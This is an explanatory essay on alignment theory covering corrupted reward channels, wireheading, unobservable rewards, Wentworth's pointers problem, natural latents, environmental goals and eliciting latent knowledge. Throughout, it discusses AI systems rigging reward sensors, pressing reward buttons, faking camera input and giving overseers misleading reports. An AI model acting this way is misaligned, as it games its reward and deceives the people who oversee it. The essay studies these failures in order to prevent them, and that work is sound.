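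Her concern could still affect her choices if the two parts of her utility weren't simply added together. For example, she might want to spend more on her own family when the strangers are doing well. Otherwise, evidence of her concern would have to come from what she says or feels, or from what she would do if she could help them. Unlike the strangers' happiness, the plaque's presence on board is something she can affect, and that is enough for her preference about it to show in her behaviour.

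### Learning from rewards that may be wrong

The woman knows what she wants and roughly how reliable the companies are. An agent that has to learn what is valuable from a reward signal that may be wrong is in a harder position. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent sees. They measure performance by regret, which is how much more true reward the agent could have got if it had known the environment from the start.

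Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. For any policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of 0.9 in one has a true reward of 0.1 in the other, but the corruption functions differ so that the agent sees the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and if it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original environment, it earns t − G in the mirror image. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original, then the most that any policy could earn in the mirror image is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so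 at least one of them is half of M − m or more. The worst policy's regret in the original environment is also M − m, and the proof uses the environment where M − m is largest.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the rewards for cakes are corrupt and the shower reward is correct. Everitt and colleagues say the theorem isn't surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, observed rewards carry no information about true ones. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so an agent with good prior information might still do well in the world it actually faces.

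Another of their results is harder to dismiss because it holds even under assumptions that make the problem easier. Only a few states are corrupt, the agent can never get trapped, it can stay in any state it likes, and high rewards are common. The agent maximises expected *true* reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. In some classes of environment that meet these conditions, its worst-case regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that the designers haven't guaranteed to be free of corruption. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1, and an ordinary reward maximiser can do just as badly.

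Two corrupt states are enough to cause this. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best given its prior and the rewards it has seen. In one possible environment, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst has the highest. The agent can't discover this because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. So a goal about the true state doesn't protect an agent if all its evidence about value comes through a channel it can't check.

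Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state from other states, for example through stories or careful human evaluations. If at most q states corrupt the agent's information, it can learn a state's true reward by observing that state either from one known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority is right. If the agent can learn every state's true reward in one of these ways and can always get from any state to any other, its average regret falls to zero over time.

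If at most one room in the building has a faulty monitor, the machine can find out whether the diamond is in the vault by checking monitors in three rooms. But the method assumes that errors depend on where the machine is when it looks, not on what it is looking at, so it would not detect a glass replica that looks like the diamond on all three monitors.

### Reward as evidence about what the designers want

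*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. Its agent assigns one set of probabilities to the rewards it might receive and another to the utility functions its designers might have. When it receives a reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give s a utility of r.

This alone doesn't prevent wireheading. The agent concludes that a state is worth exactly the reward it receives there, so it values each action at the reward it expects and behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. The numbers in the paper's chess example can be applied to the vault. Suppose the designers give a reward of 0 if the diamond stays. If it goes, they probably give −1, but there is a one-in-three chance that they want the insurance money and will give 1. The machine can let the diamond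 go and set its reward sensor to read 1. It would then take the reading as proof that they wanted the insurance money, so it values this plan at 1 and keeping the diamond at 0.

The paper's solution allows an action only if the two sets of probabilities agree about the reward in every state the action might lead to. If the machine rigs its sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the designers make a reward of 1 only one-third likely, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor. Letting the diamond go with the sensor intact is allowed, and its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. Keeping the diamond has a value of 0, so the machine keeps it.

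For allowed actions, the paper proves that the agent's value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where the sum runs over states and utility functions, B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the probability that the designers have the utility function u. The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The rule works by making the agent interpret rewards with the same probabilities it uses to predict them, which was also a condition of the argument that faking a reading can't raise an estimate.

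In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the rule restricted the other agent to states where the sensor worked. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves longer sequences to later work. The rule also permits some harmless-looking tampering. For example, the machine could keep the diamond and make its sensor always read 0, since it expects a reward of 0 anyway. It has no incentive to do this, but the rule doesn't prevent it from happening by accident. The rule also wouldn't help the robot in the shower, whose sensor fails without the robot intending it.

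### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

Kosoy studies rewards that an agent doesn't perceive but can estimate by experiment, though this often means giving something up. In one example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She may never see the result, although someone could measure it.

Kosoy begins with the conversion from states to histories, which replaces each unperceived reward with its expected value given the history. She agrees that this preserves expected utility but shows that it doesn't preserve regret. The machine might, for example, have no camera and have to pull one of two levers each day. One lever keeps the diamond in the vault until the next pull and gives a reward of 1, while the other drops it into the cellar and gives 0. The machine thinks each lever is equally likely to be the right one, and it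 can never learn which is from its observations. It starts with a reward of 0.5, and each day's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous day's.

| How rewards are counted | Total for an agent that knows the levers | Total for the machine | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5 | 5 on average | 4.5 |
| Expected rewards given the history | 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5 | 5 | 0 |

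The converted rewards are 0.5 every day, whichever lever the machine pulls. They lead to the same choices as the true rewards but don't show how much reward the machine loses through ignorance.

No agent could learn to do better here, so Kosoy restricts the rewards. She defines an *instrumental state* by the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. If no experiment could distinguish two situations, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. She also requires that the reward vary continuously and that a random mixture of states get the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

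Such an agent may spend most of its time not looking at what it cares about. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser pulling levers on a closed box of scrap metal. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal but makes the machinery inside ruin the metal's shape. The agent can look occasionally to learn which levers work, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to make any paperclips.

Kosoy also proves an upper bound on regret for an agent that sees a label for each state, can't fall into traps and can estimate the reward in a bounded time on average. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, average regret shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

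The restriction excludes some preferences people could have. Kosoy compares the excluded cases to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything anyone could observe. The plaque is slightly different, because an inspector could have looked at it before the launch. A reward for having it on board would have to apply then, since no experiment could reveal the difference once the spacecraft was out of reach. The woman already knows enough about the companies to choose well without meeting Kosoy's conditions, which matter for an agent that has to learn from scratch.

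### Histories that end

A similar difficulty arises when an agent is destroyed. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that could save someone by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives only blank observations after its destruction, all the futures in which it is destroyed lead to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward after its destruction therefore can't depend on whether the person survives. Kosoy notes that allowing unobservable rewards would solve this but remove the guarantee that the agent can learn.

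A utility function over histories also has to account for histories that end. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* lets AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories, but some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The paper discusses two interpretations. If the observations stopping means that the agent has died, the utility function must give a value to the unfinished history. If it means only that the program makes no further prediction, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, and the paper considers a cautious rule that assumes the worst one.

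Suppose the vault machine's goal is for the diamond to be there on day ten. It assigns probability 0.6 to histories in which a truthful camera shows the diamond that day, 0.1 to histories in which the camera shows an empty vault, and 0.3 to histories that end earlier. Under the cautious rule, the machine's situation has a value of 0.6, because the rule assumes the worst case, in which the diamond is gone whenever the observations stop. If they stop because someone destroys the machine, and the diamond still has a 0.9 chance of being there on day ten, the value is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87.

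The two interpretations agree when utility is a sum of rewards and the lowest possible reward is 0, since both then add nothing after the observations stop. The cautious rule has a technical advantage because it lets a program approximate a plan's value from below whenever the program can approximate the utility function from below. The death interpretation doesn't generally allow this. But the paper says that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and it identifies no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. For a machine that cares about the diamond, the right value depends on what happens in the vault after the last image.

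## Values that depend on variables in a person's own model

The designers of the vault machine decide for themselves which states count as having the diamond. A machine built to help someone else has to work out what that person's wishes refer to, and her picture of the world may differ from its own. In his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth shows how this difficulty arises even for an ideally rational person:

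1. The person has a model M, a network of variables X in which arrows run from causes to effects.
2. She chooses the action a with the highest E[u(X) | do(a), M], which is the utility her model predicts, on average, if she does a.
3. Most of the variables that u depends on are latent, including trees, cars and other people.
4. She wants these variables to have good values in fact, not just in her estimate.
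5. The variables are parts of her model, so u isn't defined outside it, and some of them may correspond to nothing in the world.

The fourth and fifth points are hard to reconcile. The input to u can't be her estimate, because tricking her into optimism wouldn't give her what she wants. But it can't be a complete physical description of the world either, since people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. To her, the variables feel like pointers to real things. Wentworth asks what, if anything, they point to, either in the world or in another agent's model. Hibbard's model-based utility raises the same question in the other direction, because his agent has to match its designers' descriptions to parts of its own model.

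The person doesn't need to have worked out every variable she cares about. Wentworth compares the person's model to a program that generates details only when she needs them, so u can depend on strangers she never meets or thinks about.

### A helper with a better model

Suppose Ruth wants her apple tree to live. She thinks it is suffering from drought, but her household robot has a better model and thinks the tree has a fungus.

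| Action | Chance that the tree lives, by Ruth's model | Chance that it lives, by the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Water it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Treat it for fungus | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the robot uses Ruth's model, it waters the tree and probably kills it. It does better by combining her utility function with its own predictions, which it can do because both models have a variable for whether the tree is alive. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a radically different model would recognise trees as a repeated pattern, since examining one tree tells you something about others.

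Ruth also leaves a meal out every evening because she wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy. The robot's model contains no ghosts, so part of her utility function has no input. The robot could go back to Ruth's model, which includes the ghost, but then it would also inherit her mistake about the tree. A helper may predict badly if it uses a person's own model, but the person's values may no longer be defined if it switches to a better one.

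Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. This would work for ideal reasoners with accurate models, but real people can't predict all the effects of an action, and some actions don't fit their models at all. For example, the model of someone living before modern science would not have included genetic engineering.

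### If there are no ghosts

On the standard view of satisfaction, what we should say about Ruth's desire depends on its exact content.

| Verdict | What Ruth wants, on this reading | Reason for the verdict | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfied | That her grandmother's ghost exist and be happy | No such ghost exists, so the content is false | Nothing, if it can't create a ghost |
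| Void | That the ghost be happy, provided there is one | The condition isn't met, as with a bet on a race that is called off | Nothing |
| Redirected | Something she associates with the ghost, such as honouring her grandmother | She would still care about this if she stopped believing in ghosts | Help with whatever that is |

Fourth, if Ruth wants every ghost to be happy, her desire is satisfied under ordinary logic because there are no unhappy ghosts. This is hard to accept as success, which suggests that people with such a desire either want ghosts to exist or have a desire that applies only if ghosts exist.

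The first two verdicts usually lead to the same choices, because each adds the same amount to the value of every option. They could lead to different choices if the robot could make something that counted as a ghost. Ruth would have a reason to want it made if she wants a happy ghost to exist, but not if she only wants any existing ghost to be happy.

Redirection makes a practical difference, so it needs evidence. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses a similar case, in which someone asks about souls but cares about something closer to moral status. We could explain his mistake or answer the question he was trying to ask. For Ruth, the best evidence would be what she did after losing her belief. If she stopped laying out the meal and felt no loss, the desire was probably conditional. If she began tending her grandmother's grave instead, she probably cared about honouring her grandmother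 all along, although her values may have changed along with her belief.

Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks the ghost case is too easy as it stands. A person who learns that there are no ghosts can just stop worrying about them. In his follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem* but with the subtitle *Clarifications/Variations*, he makes the belief more important. Almost everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain in these terms why they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Someone who lost the belief might react in any of three ways:

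- She might drop the explanations but keep the values.
- She might drop every value she had explained by ghosts and keep only the rest, such as physical pleasure and beauty.
- She might try to work out which values she would have had anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

A helper might be able to predict which of these she would do, but that wouldn't settle what she values. In Demski's version, she doesn't trust her first reaction and thinks she would need to reflect carefully to find a good one.

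One commenter called this situation contrived, because few people's values depend so heavily on a single belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will normally go on protecting her family. This is a good reason to expect ordinary people to cope with such discoveries, but it is less reassuring about a helper whose model differs from theirs in many places at once.

### Whether it is a type error to call a value satisfied

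Wentworth writes that talk of his values "actually being satisfied" is a type error. In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word given to a square root function. He means that u takes a model's variables as input, and the world isn't a set of values for those variables.

This seems to contradict the standard view, on which Ruth's desire that her tree live is satisfied if the tree lives. But her *belief* that the tree is alive also involves a variable in her model. If that prevented facts outside the model from satisfying her desire, it would also prevent them from making her belief true or false. Wentworth can't accept that conclusion, since he worries that people's models may be wrong.

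The remark is more plausible as a claim about formal utility functions. A function written in terms of "tree" can't be applied to a description of atoms until someone specifies which arrangements of atoms count as trees. For ordinary thoughts such as Ruth's, the thinker's history and surroundings may already determine this, as content externalists hold. So the standard view explains when a desire with a given content is satisfied, and the pointers problem is how to fix that content in a form a machine can use.

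The type-error remark is stronger when nothing determines what a person's value is about. Someone may value "the true spirit of the village" when no fact settles which of several things she means. It may then be neither true nor false that she got what she wanted. But this is a defect in particular concepts and doesn't show that values in general can't be satisfied. Wentworth himself says that some latent variables do seem to correspond to structures in the world.

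### Demski on whose beliefs to use

Demski agreed with Wentworth's description of the problem but thought that nobody should impose a solution from outside. How to translate a person's values into a new model partly depends on what that person wants. An ideally rational person would want a helper to maximise expected utility using her beliefs, because she expects that to lead to the best results. In Demski's example, an AI system believes the moon is made of blue cheese. If the person doesn't trust this belief, the system may make plans she has good reason to reject, even if it has her utility function exactly right.

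It might seem that the robot would then have to water the tree. But Demski is talking about Ruth's prior, meaning her probabilities before the evidence comes in, and a helper can gather evidence that she lacks. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the tree has a fungus. The robot runs a laboratory test that is positive in 95% of trees with the fungus and 1% of trees without it. If the test is positive, the probability of fungus by Ruth's own prior becomes

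0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

The robot can therefore treat the tree for fungus without replacing her beliefs. Demski argues that this approach loses nothing, because if she would trust the robot's model after seeing how it was made and how well it predicts, a helper that started from her prior would trust it too.

People's beliefs are often irrational, and critics objected strongly to giving them to a powerful machine. Demski answers that the helper should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than the one that best explains their behavior. This also gives the helper some guidance about ghosts, because people have often discovered that something they valued didn't exist, and they have opinions about which responses are sensible. However, Demski doesn't say how a helper could work out what people would endorse, and two people might endorse different priors.

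Wentworth accepted most of this, but he thought a general method for finding correspondences between models was possible, as long as it could report a failure instead of returning a wrong match. It should report a failure for ghosts, for example. He agreed that the method would not settle what to do after a failure.

### Several problems under one name

In his follow-up essay, Demski distinguishes five problems that people had been discussing under Wentworth's title.

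| Problem | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate a whole future, so a plan may look good to them and be bad |
| Compressed pointers | Designers can't write out human values, so they need a short instruction that leads a machine to learn them |
| Identifiability | Different combinations of values, beliefs and irrationality predict the same behaviour |
| Ontology mismatch | The machine's model may not contain the things people's values are about |
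| Wireheading and manipulation | A machine that is unsure what people value may do better by changing their values |

All five matter because of Goodhart's law. As Demski states it, an approximate measure of value is almost never good enough once something powerful is maximising it.

A person's values are hard to identify from their behaviour. Suppose Ruth always waters her tree. Perhaps she wants it to live and is good at choosing actions that achieve her goals, or perhaps she wants it to die and is consistently bad at choosing them. Her behaviour fits both explanations. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this, because the opposite of a person's real values can explain their behaviour just as simply. People usually understand one another, so they must make further assumptions, and a machine would need something similar.

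The genocide example belongs mainly under amplified values, and the ghosts belong under ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. Demski thinks Wentworth's essay is mostly about mismatch, and he uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think there are only the symptoms, which reinforce one another. If those psychologists are right, people who can't understand such a complicated network might still want to eliminate depression, but a machine that understands the network would have no variable called "depression".

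The machine shouldn't aim to convince people that depression has been cured. It also shouldn't use their cruder model, because that would make it worse at helping. Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between their model and its own. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that people might reject even the best one available.

Demski suggests taking the perspective of the people who want help. They can believe that a machine's estimate of depression is more accurate than their own, just as they might trust a psychiatrist whose theory of depression had produced better treatments and won a Nobel Prize. He says the machine should use models that, in people's own judgment, track what they care about. Its estimates should correlate with the true value of the variable, not with people's estimates of it, because a machine could achieve the second by fooling them.

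This proposal depends heavily on reflection in Ruth's case. She might believe that a medium tracks her grandmother's moods very well. A robot that followed the medium's reports would meet Demski's condition under her present beliefs. It would fail only if the condition used the beliefs she would hold after thinking more carefully about mediums.

Even a perfect translation would not solve the last problem in the table. A machine might make Ruth easier to please by persuading her to care less about her tree. As one solution, Demski considers having the machine serve only people's present values, which it can no longer change. But its goal would then change whenever those values did, so it might undo its own earlier work. He thinks this may be the best anyone can do, since nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with herself.

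### Kosoy's loose model

Kosoy, who has also worked on rewards that an agent can't perceive, thinks Wentworth's description of a person is too rigid. Real people learn, so what Wentworth calls a person's model is better described as a prior over many models. It is then unclear how a single utility function can apply to all those models.

Her answer has two levels. At the upper level is a loose model with a set of states S₀ and a reward r for each state. It doesn't give exact probabilities for what happens next, only a range of permitted ones. At the lower level are detailed hypotheses, each with its own set of states S and a map f from S to S₀ that respects the permitted probabilities. The reward for a detailed state s is

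R(s) = r(f(s)).

Ruth's loose model might include only the assumptions that a tree is either alive or dead and that dead trees stay dead. One hypothesis adds soil moisture, another adds fungi, and a third describes the tree cell by cell. Each hypothesis defines which of its states count as "alive", so the same reward applies to all of them. Ruth could therefore care about her tree before she knew any botany and keep caring about the same thing as she learned it.

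In the ghost case, if one of the states in S₀ is "there is no ghost", a hypothesis without ghosts can map its states to that one, which already has a value in Ruth's utility function. If every state in S₀ contains a ghost, then so does every hypothesis that refines the model. No evidence could then persuade her that there are no ghosts, and a helper that used her prior would share the delusion. Few people are that dogmatic, so Kosoy's proposal gives the ghost case a definite answer for most people.

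Like Demski, Kosoy wants the helper to use the person's prior as well as her utility function. Kosoy argues that the helper can still do better than the person because it has different inputs and can take different actions, as the robot did with its laboratory test. She treats greater intelligence as a special case, in which one of the helper's extra tools is a programmable computer.

In another exchange with Kosoy, Demski doubted that human values are attached to any single loose model. Someone may think about a forest partly as an economist and partly as a hippie, and recognise different things in each way of thinking. Combining the two takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy replied that her framework is meant for ideal agents. People have only partly consistent preferences, which change over time, and a machine would have to learn how they change. This means a machine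 can't work out what a real person values from the framework alone. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent could be sure of learning when several hypotheses predict the same observations but assign different rewards.

### Variables that any good model would find

Wentworth's own answer is that many latent variables correspond to patterns that other good models would also contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

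- **Mediation:** once its value is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** its value can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose every tree in a wood is an oak or a birch, and X₁ and X₂ are its leaf and its bark.

| | Grey bark | Brown bark | White bark | Silver bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lobed leaf | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
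| Small lobed leaf | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Large toothed leaf | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Small toothed leaf | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The species (oak in the upper half of the table, birch in the lower half) is a natural latent. Either a leaf or a piece of bark is enough to identify it, and once the species is known, the size of the leaf does not help predict the colour of the bark.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he has, if and only if hers is natural. In the example of the wood, suppose some value of Bob's variable left both species possible. Since leaf and bark are independent given that value, an oak leaf would sometimes occur with birch bark, which never happens. So Bob's variable must determine the species, even if it also includes other details.

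For the other half of the theorem, Bob can use the leaf itself as his latent variable, because leaf and bark are trivially independent given the leaf. Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if it can be worked out from the leaf. Bob could also use the bark, so her variable has to satisfy redundancy, meaning it can be worked out from either one alone.

Exact natural latents are rare, but the result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority side to within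 about 0.12 bits. Their less formal examples include the temperature of a gas, which any sizeable part of the gas reveals. The 2024 introduction *Natural Latents: The Concepts* adds the example of the general properties that different dogs share.

An older definition requires less. Suppose that on cold mornings a mirror fogs up and a man gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. The temperature explains why the two signs occur together, and someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the man's skin. But neither sign reveals the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a *stochastic* natural latent, while "cold enough for fog" is a *deterministic* one, because either sign is enough to tell whether it is true. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the translation guarantee is much cleaner for deterministic ones.

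Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. In August 2026, Lorell completed a new, computer-checked proof with the help of language models. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of the best stochastic one. C was 1,771 at first, and contributors soon reduced it to 96.

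The size of C matters in practice. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, the first version guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 1.77 bits. That guarantee is very weak, since a yes-or-no variable carries at most 1 bit. With C = 96, the limit is about 0.1 bits. The true constant is probably much smaller, though it can't be below about 1.9.

### From natural latents back to values

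The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the world into those two parts in the same way. Ruth and her robot disagree about whether the tree will survive, so the theorem applies only to other things about which they make the same predictions, such as which leaves go with which bark. Even small disagreements can matter, a weakness that Wentworth and Lorell had already described in 2024 in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

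The theorem also doesn't show that the things people value are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point to indirect evidence that minds tend to share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings, and different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. But most of these networks learned from photographs and text that people produced, so their agreement may reflect human concepts rather than patterns that any good model would find.

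Even when a latent variable is translated correctly, the value a person places on it may also fail to carry over to the translation. Suppose Ruth thinks her grandmother's ghost visits on nights when the stairs creak and the hall is cold. The robot knows that both happen when the attic window is open. "The ghost is visiting" then satisfies both conditions, and the theorem correctly matches it to "the window is open". Ruth would be glad of a visit, but that doesn't mean the robot should open the window.

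The redundancy condition is hardest to satisfy where appearances and reality can differ. If a camera and an inspector both reliably reveal whether the diamond is in the vault, its presence is redundant across their reports. Once someone tapes a picture over the lens, the camera no longer reveals whether the diamond is there, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds for that pair of observables. Similarly, a smile that may be faked doesn't reliably reveal how someone feels. The theorem can still apply if other observables reveal the hidden fact, but someone has to find them.

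Current language models use words such as "tree" and "happy" much as people do, which suggests that they have variables corresponding to many human concepts. When a commenter made this point, Wentworth replied that a corresponding variable isn't enough, because designers also need a way to aim the system at it. He imagines an AI system trained to maximise how often he presses a button. If he promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the system may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until after he presses the button.

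## Training an AI to care about what its sensors cannot guarantee

Designers usually give an AI system its goals through training, which relies on things the system or its trainers can observe, such as rewards, labels and test results. The designers want a result in the environment but have to train the system on its inputs, which Arbital calls the problem of environmental goals. Even if nobody could fool the apricot machine's observer and the machine couldn't reach the button, the machine might still change what it receives when someone presses the button, or take over the reward input directly.

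### A machine that outgrows its training

Arbital describes a toy version of the problem. The variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. At each step the machine receives a complex input, which stands for a camera image, and a simple reward R. At first the designers restrict its actions, for instance by keeping every number it outputs between 0 and 0.5. These actions can affect only some of the variables. The others stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁. Once the designers lift the restriction, the machine can produce rewards without apricots more easily than it can fetch apricots.

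The table gives some possible numbers.

| Option | Available during restricted training | Chance of an apricot | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an apricot clumsily | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fetch an apricot skilfully | No | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Press the button | No | 0 | 1 |

During restricted training, a machine that wants apricots behaves exactly like one that wants rewards. Once the restriction ends, the machine that wants apricots fetches them skilfully, while the one that wants rewards presses the button. Arbital also requires that the machine use its new abilities to get more apricots. A machine that stopped learning when the restriction ended would never press the button, but it would keep fetching apricots clumsily.

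The toy problem would be too easy if some part of the camera image always showed whether there was an apricot. The machine could then learn to care about that part of the image and appear to have solved the problem. According to Arbital, the machine must therefore eventually be able to interfere with any of its inputs, for example by putting a screen in front of the camera.

According to Arbital, ordinary training would probably produce a machine that fetches apricots at first and later switches to easier sources of reward. One reason to doubt this is Turner's objection that training with reward needn't produce a system that wants reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a mechanism that would support this objection. In the systems it considers, a learning rule attaches value to whatever the system has in mind when it gets more reward than it predicted.

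Suppose the machine gets a reward of 1 for each apricot, and each time the rule closes half the gap between the predicted and actual reward. After five apricots the machine predicts a reward of 0.97, which leaves only 0.03 unexplained. So if it then notices that a signal in its circuits accompanies every apricot, the rule attaches almost no value to the signal. The essay calls this "finders keepers".

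This protection works only while apricots and rewards go together. If the machine presses the button by accident, it gets a large reward that its interest in apricots didn't lead it to predict, and the rule may attach value to the button. The essay also mentions a possible bias towards valuing simple functions of sensory input. According to the essay, a desire for reward, if one appears, will probably compete with the system's other desires and not replace them.

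### Finding the cause or learning not to tamper

Arbital outlines two approaches to the toy problem. One is to identify E₁ as a hidden cause of the machine's inputs. The designers would look for a training method that picks out this cause while the machine is passive, and produces a machine that still pursues it once it can interfere with its inputs. Arbital suggests starting with environments structured as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, because statisticians already know a good deal about finding hidden causes in them.

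The other approach is to teach the machine not to tamper. The designers repeatedly widen its range of actions, each time adding an easier way to get rewards without fetching apricots. At first they use a second signal, Q, to tell the machine when it has obtained a reward by a fake method. Then they switch Q off, widen the range further and see whether the machine still fetches apricots. They can't rely on Q permanently because a capable enough machine could interfere with it too.

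Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, comments in the same article that training a machine not to tamper is closer to something researchers could try with existing software. But he worries that this might teach the machine only to avoid interfering with its own reward. If a stranger pressed the button at random, a machine that cared about apricots would still have a reason to fetch them, but it is less clear what a machine that had only learned not to tamper would do.

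### What labelled examples leave open

Designers might also teach a goal with labelled examples. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* sorts such proposals into three groups and illustrates them with a system meant to build bridges.

In plain supervised learning, the designers train a classifier to recognise recordings in which someone builds a bridge. A system that acts to satisfy this classifier could play a film of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add recordings of this trick labelled "not a bridge", but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

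In *model-utility learning*, the system first learns a model of the world by trying to predict its observations. The classifier then judges states of that model instead of images. Hibbard's agent works similarly but uses a description instead of labels. Such a classifier might reject an unfamiliar trick because it doesn't produce a bridge. If the system's model of the world changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

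However, the people who label the examples are also part of the world. The classifier could learn that a bridge is "whatever people recorded for this training set and labelled as a bridge". This hypothesis fits every label, including any mistakes, so it is always at least as accurate as the intended one. More examples can't rule it out, because people would have to label a counterexample both positive and negative.

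Demski's third group, *human hypothesis evaluation*, asks people to judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They might consider an imaginary world in which a bridge crosses a river but nobody is there to label it. If they say it is a bridge, the hypothesis about labels is wrong. For this to work, the system has to describe its hypotheses in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own.

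### Asking a predictor what it has left out

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to get a system to report such information. Their example is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A *predictor* uses a camera's images so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses a plan whose video looks good. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand, so the chosen plan may replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera.

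To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the interference into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor has latent knowledge of the interference, even though the predicted video doesn't show it. They want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answered truthfully, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the plan worked.

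People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They hope to get a *direct translator*, which finds what the predictor's model implies about the diamond and puts it in human terms. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
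| Training: the guard works | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| Training: someone tampers clumsily with the camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: someone tampers in a way no person could detect | No | "No" | "Yes" |

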